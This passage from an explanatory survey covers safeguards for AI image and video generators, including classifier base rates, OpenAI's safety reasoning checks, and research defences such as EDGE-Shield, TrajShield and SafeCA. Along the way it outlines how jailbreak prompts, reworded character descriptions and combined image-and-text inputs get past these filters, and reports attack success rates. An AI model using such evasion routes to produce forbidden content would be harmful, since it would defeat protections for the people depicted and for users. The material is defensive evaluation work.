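| 1 in 100 | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9% |

Researchers often build test sets in which about half the images are forbidden, because they need enough violations to measure recall. If forbidden images are very rare in a company's service, nearly every flag there can be a mistake, even from a check that had 99.5% precision on the test set.

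Higher recall would hardly help, because even if the check caught all 100 violations, only 2% of its flags would be right. For half its flags to be right, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, which is about fifty times lower.

Automatic blocking is still an option. In the example, the service would stop 95 of every 100 forbidden images and wrongly withhold one permitted image in 200. If the filter mistakes a lizard for a dragon and blocks the picture, the user can try again. Many services would accept these error rates, at least for serious harms.

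Someone has to look at a flagged image before a service closes an account or reports a person to the police. If the service acted on a single flag from this check, about 98 of every 100 such actions would be mistakes. OpenAI gives its classifier only to organisations that have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

But human review quickly becomes expensive. At 3 billion images a week, the check in the example would produce about 15 million flags. If each took 30 seconds to review, the work would require more than 4,000 people, each looking at images for 30 hours a week. Nearly all the images they saw would be harmless, which makes it easy to lose concentration, and some of the rest would be traumatic.

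Companies can reduce the burden by reviewing the most likely violations first. Google's Content Safety API, another tool in OpenAI's guide for developers, gives each image a review priority. A company can also raise the threshold for human review while blocking images automatically at a lower one. The figure from fal shows how precise high-confidence flags can be, but with a higher threshold, reviewers never see violations with lower scores.

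Evidence about the user also helps. Suppose that 1 in 100 images from accounts with several earlier violations breaks the rules. The same classifier's flags on those images would then be right 66% of the time. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes a similar combination of context-aware classifiers, abuse monitoring, and expert reviewers who look at material only after a classifier has flagged it.

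A service can also run a second automatic check on the flagged images. If it had the same error rates as the first check but made unrelated mistakes, it would keep about 90 of the 95 real violations and only 25 of the 5,000 false flags. About 78% of the remaining flags would then be correct. The gain would be smaller if the two checks made some of the same mistakes. The second check would handle only about 0.5% of the images, so the service could use a much slower, more accurate model for it.

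### Safety reasoning models

A safety reasoning model can serve as this slower check. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models that anyone can download, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. A developer using either model writes the policy it applies and can read its reasoning to find out why it made a mistake.

An ordinary classifier learns a rule from thousands of examples that people have labelled, not from a written policy, so a new rule requires new labels and more training. If the colouring-book service decided to allow friendly dragons but not frightening ones, its staff would have to label many dragon pictures. With a safety reasoning model, they could change a sentence in the policy and start testing the same day.

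OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for classifying text, so an image service could use it to check prompts but would need a different model to check images. The company's internal version, Safety Reasoner, also handles images. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to label content under written policies, rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts.

The flexibility of gpt-oss-safeguard has drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can take too much time and computing to run on everything a platform handles. In some of OpenAI's launches before October 2025, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing. The company often starts with a strict policy and a lot of computing, then adjusts the policy as it learns how people use the product.

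A smaller model may cost less to run without losing much accuracy. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. On ToxicChat, a set of messages people sent to a chatbot, the 20-billion-parameter model scored 79.9%, the 120-billion-parameter model 79.3%, and Safety Reasoner 81.3%. On an older set of moderation examples, both open models scored 82.9%. These tests used text, and model size may matter more for judging images.

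OpenAI also reduces computation by running small, fast classifiers first. In areas such as biology and self-harm, these classifiers select relevant content with high recall, and Safety Reasoner then examines what they select. This is the two-stage arrangement from the previous calculation, and it has the same weakness, because Safety Reasoner can't catch content that the small classifiers miss.

A service can also show the result immediately and let the safety model finish checking it afterwards. The user waits less, and the company can still intervene if the model finds a violation. This is riskier for pictures than for a long conversation, because the user may have saved the image before the check is finished. It makes more sense for finding accounts that repeatedly break the rules.

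In ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI's safety reasoning model checks each finished image before the user sees it. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, the model caught 87.3% of the violating images from the ordinary mode and 76.9% of those from the thinking mode. These figures don't include what the prompt checks would have caught. The thinking mode had already turned many bad requests into safe images, so the remaining violations may have been harder to recognise.

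Another model decided which images counted as violations, by the consensus of ten judgements. If that model and the safety reasoning model both missed the same kinds of violation, those images would not appear in the figures. OpenAI's system card also gives no false-positive rate for the image check, so readers can't calculate how many of its refusals in ordinary use are mistakes.

The same system card describes a rule that OpenAI added after testing the generator before release. An expert had found that the generator could sometimes produce diagrams accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous substances. OpenAI wrote a version of its biological-risk policy for images and had the safety reasoning model apply it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. In a test on 772 images of this kind, recall and precision were comparable to those of its checks on text, though OpenAI doesn't give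 the numbers.

### Checking an image while it forms

EDGE-Shield, the filter by Taniguchi and colleagues, is designed to detect a forbidden image before it is finished, to save computing. It compares the unfinished image with stored reference images of protected characters and people. The operator can add someone to the list without training a model.

Before the service starts, an image encoder turns each reference image into an embedding and scales it to length 1. The software stores these embeddings as the rows of a matrix $R$. During generation, it works as follows:

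1. At a chosen denoising step, it takes the current latent $z_t$ and the predicted velocity $v$, and estimates the finished latent as $z_t + (1 - t)v$.
2. The generator's own decoder turns this estimate into a picture.
3. The image encoder turns the picture into an embedding $e$.
4. The software computes $s = R\,e/\|e\|$. This single multiplication gives the cosine similarity between the picture and every reference image.
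5. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the service stops generating. Otherwise it continues.

The estimate improves as the picture forms. If the predicted velocity is wrong by $\delta$, the estimate is wrong by $(1 - t)\delta$. The same velocity error therefore makes the estimate's error ten times as large at the start, when $t = 0$, as at $t = 0.9$.

The filter can work earlier with some generators than with others. With Z-Image-Turbo, the estimate after the first of 9 steps already resembles the final image. With Qwen-Image, the estimates become useful only between steps 20 and 30 of 50. Taniguchi and colleagues therefore checked Z-Image-Turbo at step 1 and Qwen-Image at step 25. When they decoded Z-Image-Turbo's noisy latent directly, without the estimate, the filter did no better than guessing for the first three steps.

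They tested the filter on two collections of prompts for particular faces and characters, one of which also includes artistic styles. Each item had one prompt that asked for it and one unrelated prompt. They report accuracy as ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden image scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. The score is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The times run from the start of generation to the filter's decision.

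| Filter | ROC-AUC, Z-Image-Turbo | Time | ROC-AUC, Qwen-Image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel comparison (normalised L2) | 0.417 | 2.14 s | 0.431 | 22.00 s |
| DiffSim | 0.706 | 2.17 s | 0.719 | 22.23 s |
| LLaVA-Guard | 0.493 | 2.43 s | 0.474 | 22.50 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.696 | 25.66 s | 0.691 | 32.42 s |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.841 | 2.41 s | 0.831 | 23.08 s |
| EDGE-Shield with SigLIP | 0.846 | 0.40 s | 0.843 | 11.62 s |
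| EDGE-Shield with Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 0.857 | 0.45 s | 0.844 | 12.11 s |

EDGE-Shield was about as accurate as the best filter that checked the finished picture. Taniguchi and colleagues report that it cut the time to a decision by about 79% with Z-Image-Turbo and about 50% with Qwen-Image. With Qwen-Image, the most accurate version saved slightly less time, 45% compared with the fastest alternative and 48% compared with Qwen3-VL.

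EDGE-Shield is faster than Qwen3-VL in this comparison because it checks images early and uses stored embeddings. Most of the time saved comes from checking early, and a service could presumably give Qwen3-VL the same early estimate. The stored embeddings matter more when there are many reference images. Qwen3-VL took about 0.3 seconds to compare a picture with one reference, so 140 comparisons, one after another, would take about 40 seconds. EDGE-Shield's time stayed almost constant as the list grew from 10 to 140 items, without losing accuracy.

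A large service might need tens of thousands of references, a scale that Taniguchi and colleagues leave for future work. False matches could then become a serious problem, because each reference is another chance for a permitted picture to exceed the threshold. If a permitted picture had a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any one reference, and these chances were independent, it would have a 63% chance of matching at least one of 10,000. Raising the threshold would reduce false matches, but the filter would miss more real ones.

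Accuracy also depends on what the filter protects. With Z-Image-Turbo and the best encoder, ROC-AUC was 0.988 for both characters and faces in the larger collection. In the smaller one, it was 0.827 for characters, 0.845 for faces and 0.645 for artistic styles. Two pictures in the same style can show different subjects, so their embeddings may not be close. The filter is promising for recognising a particular face or cartoon character, but not for protecting an illustrator's style.

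Even a score of 0.85 is modest for a check that would run on every picture. Half of the test prompts asked for something forbidden, and precision can fall sharply when violations are rare, as the earlier calculation showed. The best threshold also varied, from about 0.7 with CLIP and SigLIP to about 0.4 with Qwen3-VL-Embedding, so an operator who changes the encoder has to choose a new threshold.

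### What an early decision saves

The reported savings are in the time taken to reach a decision, not the time a user waits for a permitted picture. If EDGE-Shield clears a picture after the first of nine steps, the generator must still complete the other eight. The check therefore adds to the user's wait unless the service runs it alongside the remaining steps.

An early check can even increase total computing. It adds a pass through the decoder, because the service still has to decode the finished latent of every picture it allows. Suppose the filter stops 0.51% of all pictures, as in the base-rate example. Stopping one on Z-Image-Turbo saves about 1.7 seconds, or 0.009 seconds per picture when averaged over all pictures. The check therefore saves computing only if it adds less than 0.009 seconds of work per picture. For Qwen-Image, the limit is about 0.05 seconds.

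For Z-Image-Turbo this would be hard to achieve. Just switching from SigLIP to the larger encoder added 0.05 seconds to the decision. Early stopping makes more sense for slow generators and for services that receive many forbidden requests. If half the requests were forbidden, as in the test, it would save an average of over 0.8 seconds per picture on Z-Image-Turbo. A quicker refusal also lets an attacker try again sooner, so a service might want to delay its reply or limit the number of attempts.

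Other filters also work during generation, including the one in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*. Taniguchi and colleagues cite Wukong, a 2026 system that looks for "not safe for work" content in unfinished images. It needs training for the content it detects. OpenAI says Safety Reasoner evaluates the output of its image generators and its video model Sora 2 step by step, and blocks unsafe results in real time. OpenAI gives no accuracy or timing figures, so we can't compare it with EDGE-Shield.

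There is little evidence on how well EDGE-Shield resists attackers. Taniguchi and colleagues discuss prompts that describe a character without naming it, which can get past a text check but still produce a recognisable picture. EDGE-Shield has an advantage there because it ignores the prompt. But an adaptive attacker would target the filter itself, for example by looking for requests whose early estimates differ from the finished picture, and success against reworded prompts doesn't show how EDGE-Shield would handle that. A service that stops some pictures early would therefore still want to check the finished ones. This takes extra computing, so early stopping has to save more to make up for it.

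## Protecting video generators

A video generator needs the same safeguards as an image generator, but its output is harder to check. A clip contains hundreds of frames and may also have speech and music. The movement in a clip can break a rule even when no single frame does.

### Harm that no single frame shows

Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call this last problem temporal risk in *T2VSafetyBench*, a collection of 4,400 unsafe prompts for testing video generators. A gesture can be offensive even if every pose in it is harmless. A portrait of a real person can insult them by slowly turning into an animal. A sign can show half of a slur and, a second later, the other half.

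A video generator can add harmful content that the prompt didn't ask for. If someone asks the colouring-book service for a video of an egg hatching on a castle tower, the prompt doesn't specify what hatches, and the video may well show a dragon. *TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence against this problem, points out that generators continue a scene in whatever way seems plausible, so a prompt for a heated argument can produce a video that ends in a fight.

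Sound needs its own checks. A service can transcribe generated speech and run a text classifier on the transcript, but the transcript leaves out music, sound effects and tone, and doesn't show whose voice the clip imitates. A harmless sentence can also become a problem when a realistic video shows a politician saying it.

Many video generators also accept a starting picture. Ma and colleagues showed how a harmless picture and a harmless sentence can together produce a forbidden clip.

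### What one frame a second can miss

A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. Checking one frame per second of video requires 10 checks, about 96% fewer than checking every frame. If each check took 0.1 seconds, the total time would fall from 24 seconds to 1.

But suppose a forbidden image appears for only six frames in a row, a quarter of a second. A service that inspects every 24th frame has a 6 in 24 chance of seeing it, or 25%. More generally, if the harm lasts $d$ frames and the service inspects every $n$th frame, the chance that it inspects a harmful one is

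$\min(1,\ d/n)$

The service would have to inspect every sixth frame to be sure of seeing at least one frame from any run of six. That makes 40 frames per clip, four times as many as before. The classifier also has to recognise the harm in the frames it inspects.

Checking more frames raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the check wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pictures, and the service blocks a clip if any frame is flagged. If the mistakes were independent, the service would block about 5% of harmless clips when checking 10 frames and 70% when checking all 240. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure for 240 frames would probably be much lower, but a threshold chosen for single pictures may still be too strict for video.

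*T2VShield* (2025) presents a defence that works on both the prompt and the finished video. It argues that ordinary output checks perform poorly because harm appears in only a few frames. Without protection, 55.6% of attack prompts produced a harmful video from CogVideoX, an open generator. Checking ten evenly spaced frames with a small image classifier reduced this only to 54.9%, and checking one frame a second with GPT-4o reduced it to 47.2%. Checking too few frames is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the researchers also used GPT-4o to judge which videos were harmful.

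Before generation, T2VShield has a vision-language model rewrite the prompt, using examples of harmful and harmless videos. After generation, it checks the whole clip, then overlapping sections of about 15 frames and about 5 frames. In each section, an image classifier examines sampled frames while a vision-language model describes what happens, and a text classifier checks the description. A single flagged section blocks the clip. In a test of the separate parts, rewriting alone reduced the attack success rate to 29.7%, and adding the output check reduced it to 22.4%.

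Checking every frame separately would still miss temporal risk, which comes from actions that no single frame shows. The written description can mention such an action, although the model writing the description may leave the action out.

Tests of defences can also miss harm that appears only briefly. In T2VSafetyBench, GPT-4 judges each video from one frame a second, which can make a defence look more effective than it is. However, Miao and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with people's scores in most categories.

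### The safeguards on Sora 2

Sora 2 was OpenAI's video and audio generator. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes safeguards at several points:

- Text and image classifiers checked the user's request, and could block it before generation.
- After generation, safety models checked video frames, a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene.
- Classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a safety reasoning model could then block the finished video.

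At launch, OpenAI also prevented users from uploading videos and restricted uploads of pictures that showed a photorealistic person. The service blocked videos of real people unless they had agreed to appear through the cameo feature, and it didn't make videos of public figures from text. If a classifier detected a possible child in an uploaded picture, OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to whatever the user made from it.

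To test the checks on finished videos, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from testers who were trying to get forbidden content. It ran these prompts through a version of the generator that had not been trained to refuse, then measured what the production safeguards blocked.

| Category | Violating videos caught | Permitted videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
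| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

These figures cover only the output checks, so the whole system probably stopped more. As with OpenAI's image tests, the false-positive rates may not reflect ordinary use. OpenAI doesn't say how many frames the checks inspected, and it gives no separate results for sound or for harm that appears only when frames are viewed together.

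OpenAI later loosened its rules on uploads. According to its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could by March turn photographs of family and friends into videos after declaring that they had those people's consent. These videos had stricter rules than others, and the rules were stricter still if the photograph showed someone who looked young. Because users could lie about having consent, the stricter rules had to limit the damage when they did. For audio, OpenAI scanned speech transcripts and blocked attempts to imitate living artists or existing music, but acknowledged that perfect protection was difficult.

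OpenAI closed Sora's website and app on April 26, 2026, and scheduled developer access to end on September 24, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. When OpenAI announced the closure, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora had been using a significant amount of computing power while AI companies were short of it.

### TrajShield: predicting the story before generation

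TrajShield uses a language model to work out where a prompt is likely to lead, then changes the story if it leads somewhere forbidden. It doesn't need access to the generator, and works as follows:

1. The language model separates the prompt into the scene, the action and the user's main purpose. The scene includes the characters, setting and visual style. The model divides the action into a beginning, a middle and an end, filling in anything the user left out.
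2. It gives each of these three stages three risk scores between 0 and 1. One is for harmful content in the stage itself, one for a dangerous change from the previous stage, and one for where the story would go if it continued. The highest of the three counts as the risk for that stage.
3. It finds the earliest stage whose risk exceeds a threshold. If there is none, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged.
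4. Otherwise, the language model writes a new continuation from that stage onwards. It has to keep the scene and everything that happened earlier, and stay as close as it can to the user's purpose.

In the egg example, the video would begin with an egg on the tower, show a crack in the shell in the middle, and end with a dragon climbing out. TrajShield might keep the castle and the egg but have a lizard hatch instead.

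Zou and colleagues tested TrajShield on six commercial generators (Pixverse 5.5, Hailuo 2.3, Kling 2.1, Seedance 1.5 Pro, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2) using 700 openly unsafe prompts from T2VSafetyBench. Without TrajShield, between 51.4% and 90.7% of the prompts produced a harmful video, depending on the generator; with it, between 15.6% and 20.9% did. For the three kinds of temporal risk, the average rate across generators fell from about 67% to 14%.

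Much of this improvement seems to come from planning the action, since simply asking a language model to make the prompt safe worked less well. On Sora 2, 51.6% of the prompts still succeeded with that approach, compared with 20.9% with TrajShield.

Zou and colleagues also ran a smaller test on 50 real-world unsafe prompts from SafeWatch, a large collection of material for testing video safety. Without the defence, 20% to 48% of the prompts led to harmful videos. The defence reduced this to below 6% on every generator, and to zero on Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. However, with only 50 prompts, a generator with a true rate of nearly 6% could still produce no harmful videos by chance.

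The figures for unprotected Sora 2 are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. Zou and colleagues found that 96% of their prompts for pornography and 92% of those for violence succeeded, while OpenAI reported that its output checks alone caught over 95% of violating videos in similar categories. Human reviewers largely agreed with the automatic judge about Sora's overall rate, so a faulty judge probably doesn't explain the difference. The two tests used different prompts and definitions of harm, and the safeguards may have depended on how the researchers accessed the generator. The gap is too large to treat either set of figures as a reliable estimate of what ordinary users could get past the safeguards.

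TrajShield's results also depend on the language model. On Kling, the share of gore prompts that succeeded ranged from 16% with Kimi K2 to 42% with Grok 4 Fast. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that three stages may not capture a long or complicated clip.

### VideoEraser: steering all the frames together

A defence inside the generator can respond to what the model is drawing, but it has to treat frames consistently, because the picture may flicker if it corrects one frame strongly and the next weakly. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), who present a more recent erasure method called *CleanVideo*, add that a forbidden subject emerges gradually and varies from frame to frame, so a fixed correction can miss it or blur the video.

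Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoEraser*, combine two methods from image generation. First, they find the words that pull the prompt towards a forbidden subject and adjust their embeddings, much as SAFREE does. During generation, they then steer the predicted noise away from the subject. At step $t$ of $T$, the strength of the steering is

$\mu = w_0\,\frac{t}{T} \cdot \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} |\epsilon_p^f - \epsilon_e^f|$

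where $F$ is the number of frames, $\epsilon_p^f$ and $\epsilon_e^f$ are the noise predictions for frame $f$ with the user's prompt and with the forbidden subject, and $w_0$ is a constant. Averaging over the frames gives them all the same strength, which helps keep the video smooth. As in Safe Latent Diffusion, the early steps get little steering, and the correction applies only when the two predictions are close.

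On AnimateDiff, an open generator, VideoEraser reduced a detector's average score for erased objects from 77.4% to 3.5%, and recognition of celebrities from 59.6% to 5.0%. It was less effective against artists' styles, which remained recognisable in 55% of videos, down from 93%. It also damaged permitted content, lowering the average score for unrelated objects from 71.8% to 60.1%. Existing sets of prompts optimised to produce nudity succeeded in 11% to 39% of attempts, compared with 56% to 96% without protection.

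Much of this work uses open generators, because researchers need access to the model. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), for example, uses Wan2.2 and CogVideoX to test a method for choosing which layers to edit.

### SafeCA: weakening unusual attention

Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCA*, look for attacks in cross-attention, where the words of the prompt influence the forming video. They compared 128 jailbreak prompts with 128 harmless ones and found that the attention patterns grew further apart as denoising continued, especially in the deeper layers. SafeCA therefore tries to correct unusual patterns early, before the differences build up:

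1. Before the service starts, the developer runs a set of harmless prompts, about 64 in the tests, and records the attention patterns. The researchers used the first 60 denoising steps and the 16 attention layers with the largest differences.
2. For each step and layer, the software stores the mean, the spread and the main directions of the harmless patterns. It also sets a threshold, for example at the 85th percentile.
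3. When a user sends a prompt, the software measures how far the attention to each word lies above the harmless mean, in standard deviations. Call this $z$ and the threshold $\tau$. If $z$ exceeds $\tau$, it multiplies the word's influence by $e^{-0.7(z - \tau)}$. A word two units above the threshold keeps about a quarter of its influence.
4. A second correction limits attention that remains too far from the harmless mean. A third slightly weakens the words' influence if the pattern as a whole has moved too far from the harmless ones.
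5. The generator continues with the adjusted attention. Its weights stay the same.

On T2VSafetyBench, 54.3% of attack prompts succeeded without a defence. The success rate fell to 34.7% with the first correction, 27.8% with the first two, and 23.9% with all three.

The corrections also affect harmless prompts. With a threshold at the 85th percentile, about 15% of the original harmless measurements would exceed it. Liang and colleagues compared protected and unprotected videos from 100 harmless prompts using SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. SafeCA scored 0.34, compared with 0.19 for SAFREE and 0.11 for VideoEraser. Even with SafeCA, the protected videos differ noticeably from the unprotected ones, though they may be just as good.

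### What the comparison and its times mean

Liang and colleagues compared SafeCA with other defences on 280 attack prompts from T2VSafetyBench. The middle column shows the share of prompts that produced a harmful video. The times are those they list for each defence, but they don't state in the table whether these include video generation.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Listed time |
|---|---|---|
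| None | 54.3% | not given |
| Keyword list | 45.4% | 0.02 s |
| VideoEraser | 43.3% | 672.7 s |
| SAFREE | 39.6% | 545.1 s |
| T2VShield | 29.7% | 17.1 s |
| SafeCA | 23.9% | 0.1 s |

SafeCA has the best result, but its lead over T2VShield is uncertain. The difference is about 16 of the 280 prompts. The 29.7% is also the figure *T2VShield* gives for its prompt rewriting alone, whereas the full system, with the output check, reached 22.4%. Siyuan Liang is the first author of both papers. The newer comparison probably left out the output check, in which case the full T2VShield may be about as effective as SafeCA.

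The listed times appear to mix the time a defence adds with totals that include making the video. Liang and colleagues describe SafeCA's 0.1 seconds as added time. T2VShield's 17.1 seconds is almost certainly added time too, because the earlier paper timed it by the same method as a keyword list, which took a thousandth of a second per prompt, too short to include making a video.

The times for SAFREE and VideoEraser probably include generating the video. When Xu and colleagues timed both on CogVideoX, SAFREE added almost nothing to the generation time and VideoEraser added 49%. If SAFREE adds so little, generation must take up nearly all of its 545.1 seconds. Even if SAFREE added the 42% that Huang and colleagues measured for images, generation would still take about 384 seconds. A video made with SafeCA would need that generation time too, so the user would wait much longer than SafeCA's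 0.1 seconds.

It is also unclear which hardware produced the times. Liang and colleagues say they ran all their experiments on one NVIDIA A40, a graphics processor for data centres. But the times for SAFREE and T2VShield almost exactly match those in the earlier paper, which reports 54,500 and 1,701 seconds per 100 videos on an H100, a much faster processor. Liang's team may have reused the earlier measurements. SafeCA could still be very fast, since its corrections need little arithmetic, but the table isn't a fair test of how much faster it is.

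### Could a commercial service use these methods?

TrajShield would be the easiest to add because it works on the prompt and has already been tested with commercial generators. A company that rents someone else's generator could use it. The added delay would depend on the language model. Zou and colleagues' main tests don't measure this delay, but a few seconds would matter little if the video took minutes to generate.

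T2VShield can also protect closed generators. In the 2025 tests, it reduced the attack success rate from 75.5% to 9.1% on Kling, from 31.3% to 14.7% on Pika and from 28.7% to 14.2% on Luma.

SafeCA and VideoEraser need access to the generator's internal calculations. The company running the generator has this access, but its business customers usually don't. For closed generators, Liang and colleagues suggest using SafeCA's signals to find suspicious words and rewrite the prompt. They illustrate this with one prompt for Sora, which isn't enough to estimate how often the method would work.

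Even a company with full access would have to adapt SafeCA. The researchers applied it to the first 60 denoising steps, but the five open generators in Xu and colleagues' tests use only 25 or 50 in total. SafeCA also relies on cross-attention layers, so it might not transfer directly to a generator that combines words and pictures differently. Collecting new harmless patterns after each model update should take little work, since 64 prompts were enough in the tests, but checking that ordinary customers still like their videos would take more.

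VideoEraser's extra computing is harder to justify for a service that already struggles with the cost of generation.

None of these defences checks sound, and TrajShield doesn't check a starting picture. A service that accepts photographs and generates speech would still need to check the picture and prompt together, and to run a transcript check like the one OpenAI used for Sora 2.

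## How commercial services combine these safeguards

A commercial service can run several safeguards on the same request, so that one catches some of what another misses. OpenAI describes how it does this in the system cards it publishes with new models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, which lets other companies build the generator into their own products. OpenAI's arrangement tells us little about how Google, Adobe, Midjourney, xAI or Black Forest Labs protect their generators.

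### A request's path through ChatGPT Images

OpenAI's first safeguard comes before any request. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce explicit and other harmful material in the training data. Once the generator is in use, a request goes through these stages:

1. A prompt check compares the request with OpenAI's policy. If it finds a violation, the service refuses.
2. A safety reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the monitor, examines all the text and pictures on their way to the generator. If any of them break the policy, generation doesn't start.
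3. The generator makes the image.
4. The monitor examines the finished image, and the user sees it only if it passes.
5. Automated systems and human reviewers later look for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts responsible.

The same monitor works at the second and fourth stages. If it misapplies a rule at the second stage, it may do so again at the fourth, although it can then also check the finished image.

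OpenAI has changed the first stage since April 2026, when it used trained classifiers to check prompts for ChatGPT Images 2.0. By September, it was using language models to apply its policy to prompts for Images 2.5. In tests by Jin and colleagues, language models recognised copyrighted characters and political figures better than small classifiers did, but some wrongly flagged many more harmless prompts. OpenAI doesn't report separate results for its prompt check, so we can't tell whether the change improved recognition or caused more harmless prompts to be flagged.

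OpenAI also adapts its rules to what a generator can do. It tested the Images 2.5 models on questions it normally uses to measure language models' knowledge of biology and hacking. Each model had to draw an image containing its working and a final answer, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither model reached the level that OpenAI classes as "High" in either field. As a precaution, the company still applies the biology policy it wrote for Images 2.0 to all of the generator's inputs and outputs.

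### How much a second check adds

The system card for Images 2.0 gives separate results for the prompt check and the monitor's check on finished images. OpenAI generated 3,112 images in the ordinary mode from prompts designed to break its rules. An automatic grader judged that 685 of the images did so. OpenAI then worked out which of the 685 each check would have caught. The company published the totals and some of the combinations, and subtraction gives the rest:

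| | Image check caught it | Image check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check caught it | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt check missed it | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

The image check caught 87.3% of the violating images and the prompt check 77.2%, so they missed 12.7% and 22.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss

$0.127 \times 0.228 = 0.029$

or 2.9% of the violating images, which is about 20. In fact, both missed 27, or 3.9%.

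The two checks therefore shared some mistakes, but not many. The prompt check caught 69% of the images that the image check missed, compared with 78% of those that the image check caught. This difference amounts to only seven images. If the mistakes were unrelated, an association this strong would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

Without the prompt check, users would have seen 87 of the violating images instead of 27. The 60 that only this check caught were 8.8% of all the violating images, but most of those that would otherwise have reached users. When one check is already good, even a modest second check can catch most of the violating images that the first one misses, provided that it makes different mistakes.

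### Why weaker checks can give the same result

OpenAI tested the thinking mode of Images 2.0 with the same prompts, running them more than once to collect enough violations, for a total of 6,944 images. The two checks together caught 87.5% of the violating images, compared with 96.1% in the ordinary mode, so the share they missed was about three times as large (12.5% compared with 3.9%).

The difference arises because each check did worse on these images, not because both checks tended to miss the same ones. The image check alone missed 23.1% of the violating images, and the prompt check alone missed 52.2%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two checks together would miss 12.0%, which is close to the actual figure. The weaker results fit the earlier explanation that the thinking mode had already turned many of the obvious requests into something safe, leaving harder cases for the checks.

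As a result, the thinking mode also produced far fewer violating images in the first place. The share of unsafe images that reach the user is

$\text{share made} \times \text{share missed}$

The share of unsafe outcomes is 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.87%, in the ordinary mode and 6.7% × 12.5%, or about 0.84%, in the thinking mode. OpenAI accordingly reports safe outcomes of 99.1% and 99.2%, respectively.

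OpenAI's counts also show how many unsafe images would have reached the user with fewer checks:

| Checks in use | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Prompt check only | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Image check only | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Both | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The checks have higher recall in the ordinary mode, but the thinking mode generates fewer unsafe images before blocking, so a user is about equally likely to see an unsafe image in either. Comparing the modes on a single layer's score can mislead a customer because each layer affects which cases reach the next.

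The final percentage can also hide a heavy dependence on one layer. The thinking mode relies more than the ordinary mode on the language model to make requests safe. Suppose an attacker stopped it from doing so, and the share of violating images rose to the ordinary mode's 22.0%. If the checks still missed 12.5% of the violating images, about 2.8% of all images would be both unsafe and visible to the user. The true figure might be lower, because the additional violations could be easier to recognise. But a service that relies this much on one layer should test what happens when that layer fails.

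None of these figures measures how the safeguards affect other users, so a system that refused every request would get a perfect score for safe outcomes. OpenAI (2025) reported how often the image generator built into GPT-4o complied with acceptable requests, but the cards for 2.0 and 2.5 don't report this.

### The results for Images 2.5

OpenAI tested two Images 2.5 models, Flare and Sunburst, with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts for comparison. Flare is faster, and OpenAI recommends it for most developers, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Sunburst is slower but gives more control over details. The table shows the share of prompts that led to an unsafe image the safeguards didn't block.

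| Policy area | Images 2.0 | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Sexual content | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Political content | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Help with wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
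| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

Most of the figures improved, but OpenAI notes that none of the differences from Images 2.0 was statistically significant. It used McNemar's test, which suits two systems tested on the same prompts. The test uses only the prompts on which one version failed and the other succeeded. It calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if either version were equally likely to be the one that failed on each prompt.

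Sexual content shows why even a large relative improvement can fail this test. The percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, with four unsafe images from Images 2.0 and one from Sunburst. In the most favourable case, Sunburst avoided three of the old failures and added none. If the two models were equally safe, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, far above the usual 5% limit for significance. The fall in extremism from 2.56% to zero probably represents a single image out of 39.

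The new models may still be safer, because the test may have been too small to detect a real improvement. To have an 80% chance of confirming an overall fall from 1.64% to 1.09%, OpenAI would need roughly 7,000 prompts, assuming that the two versions' failures were independent. The published percentages suggest that it used far fewer.

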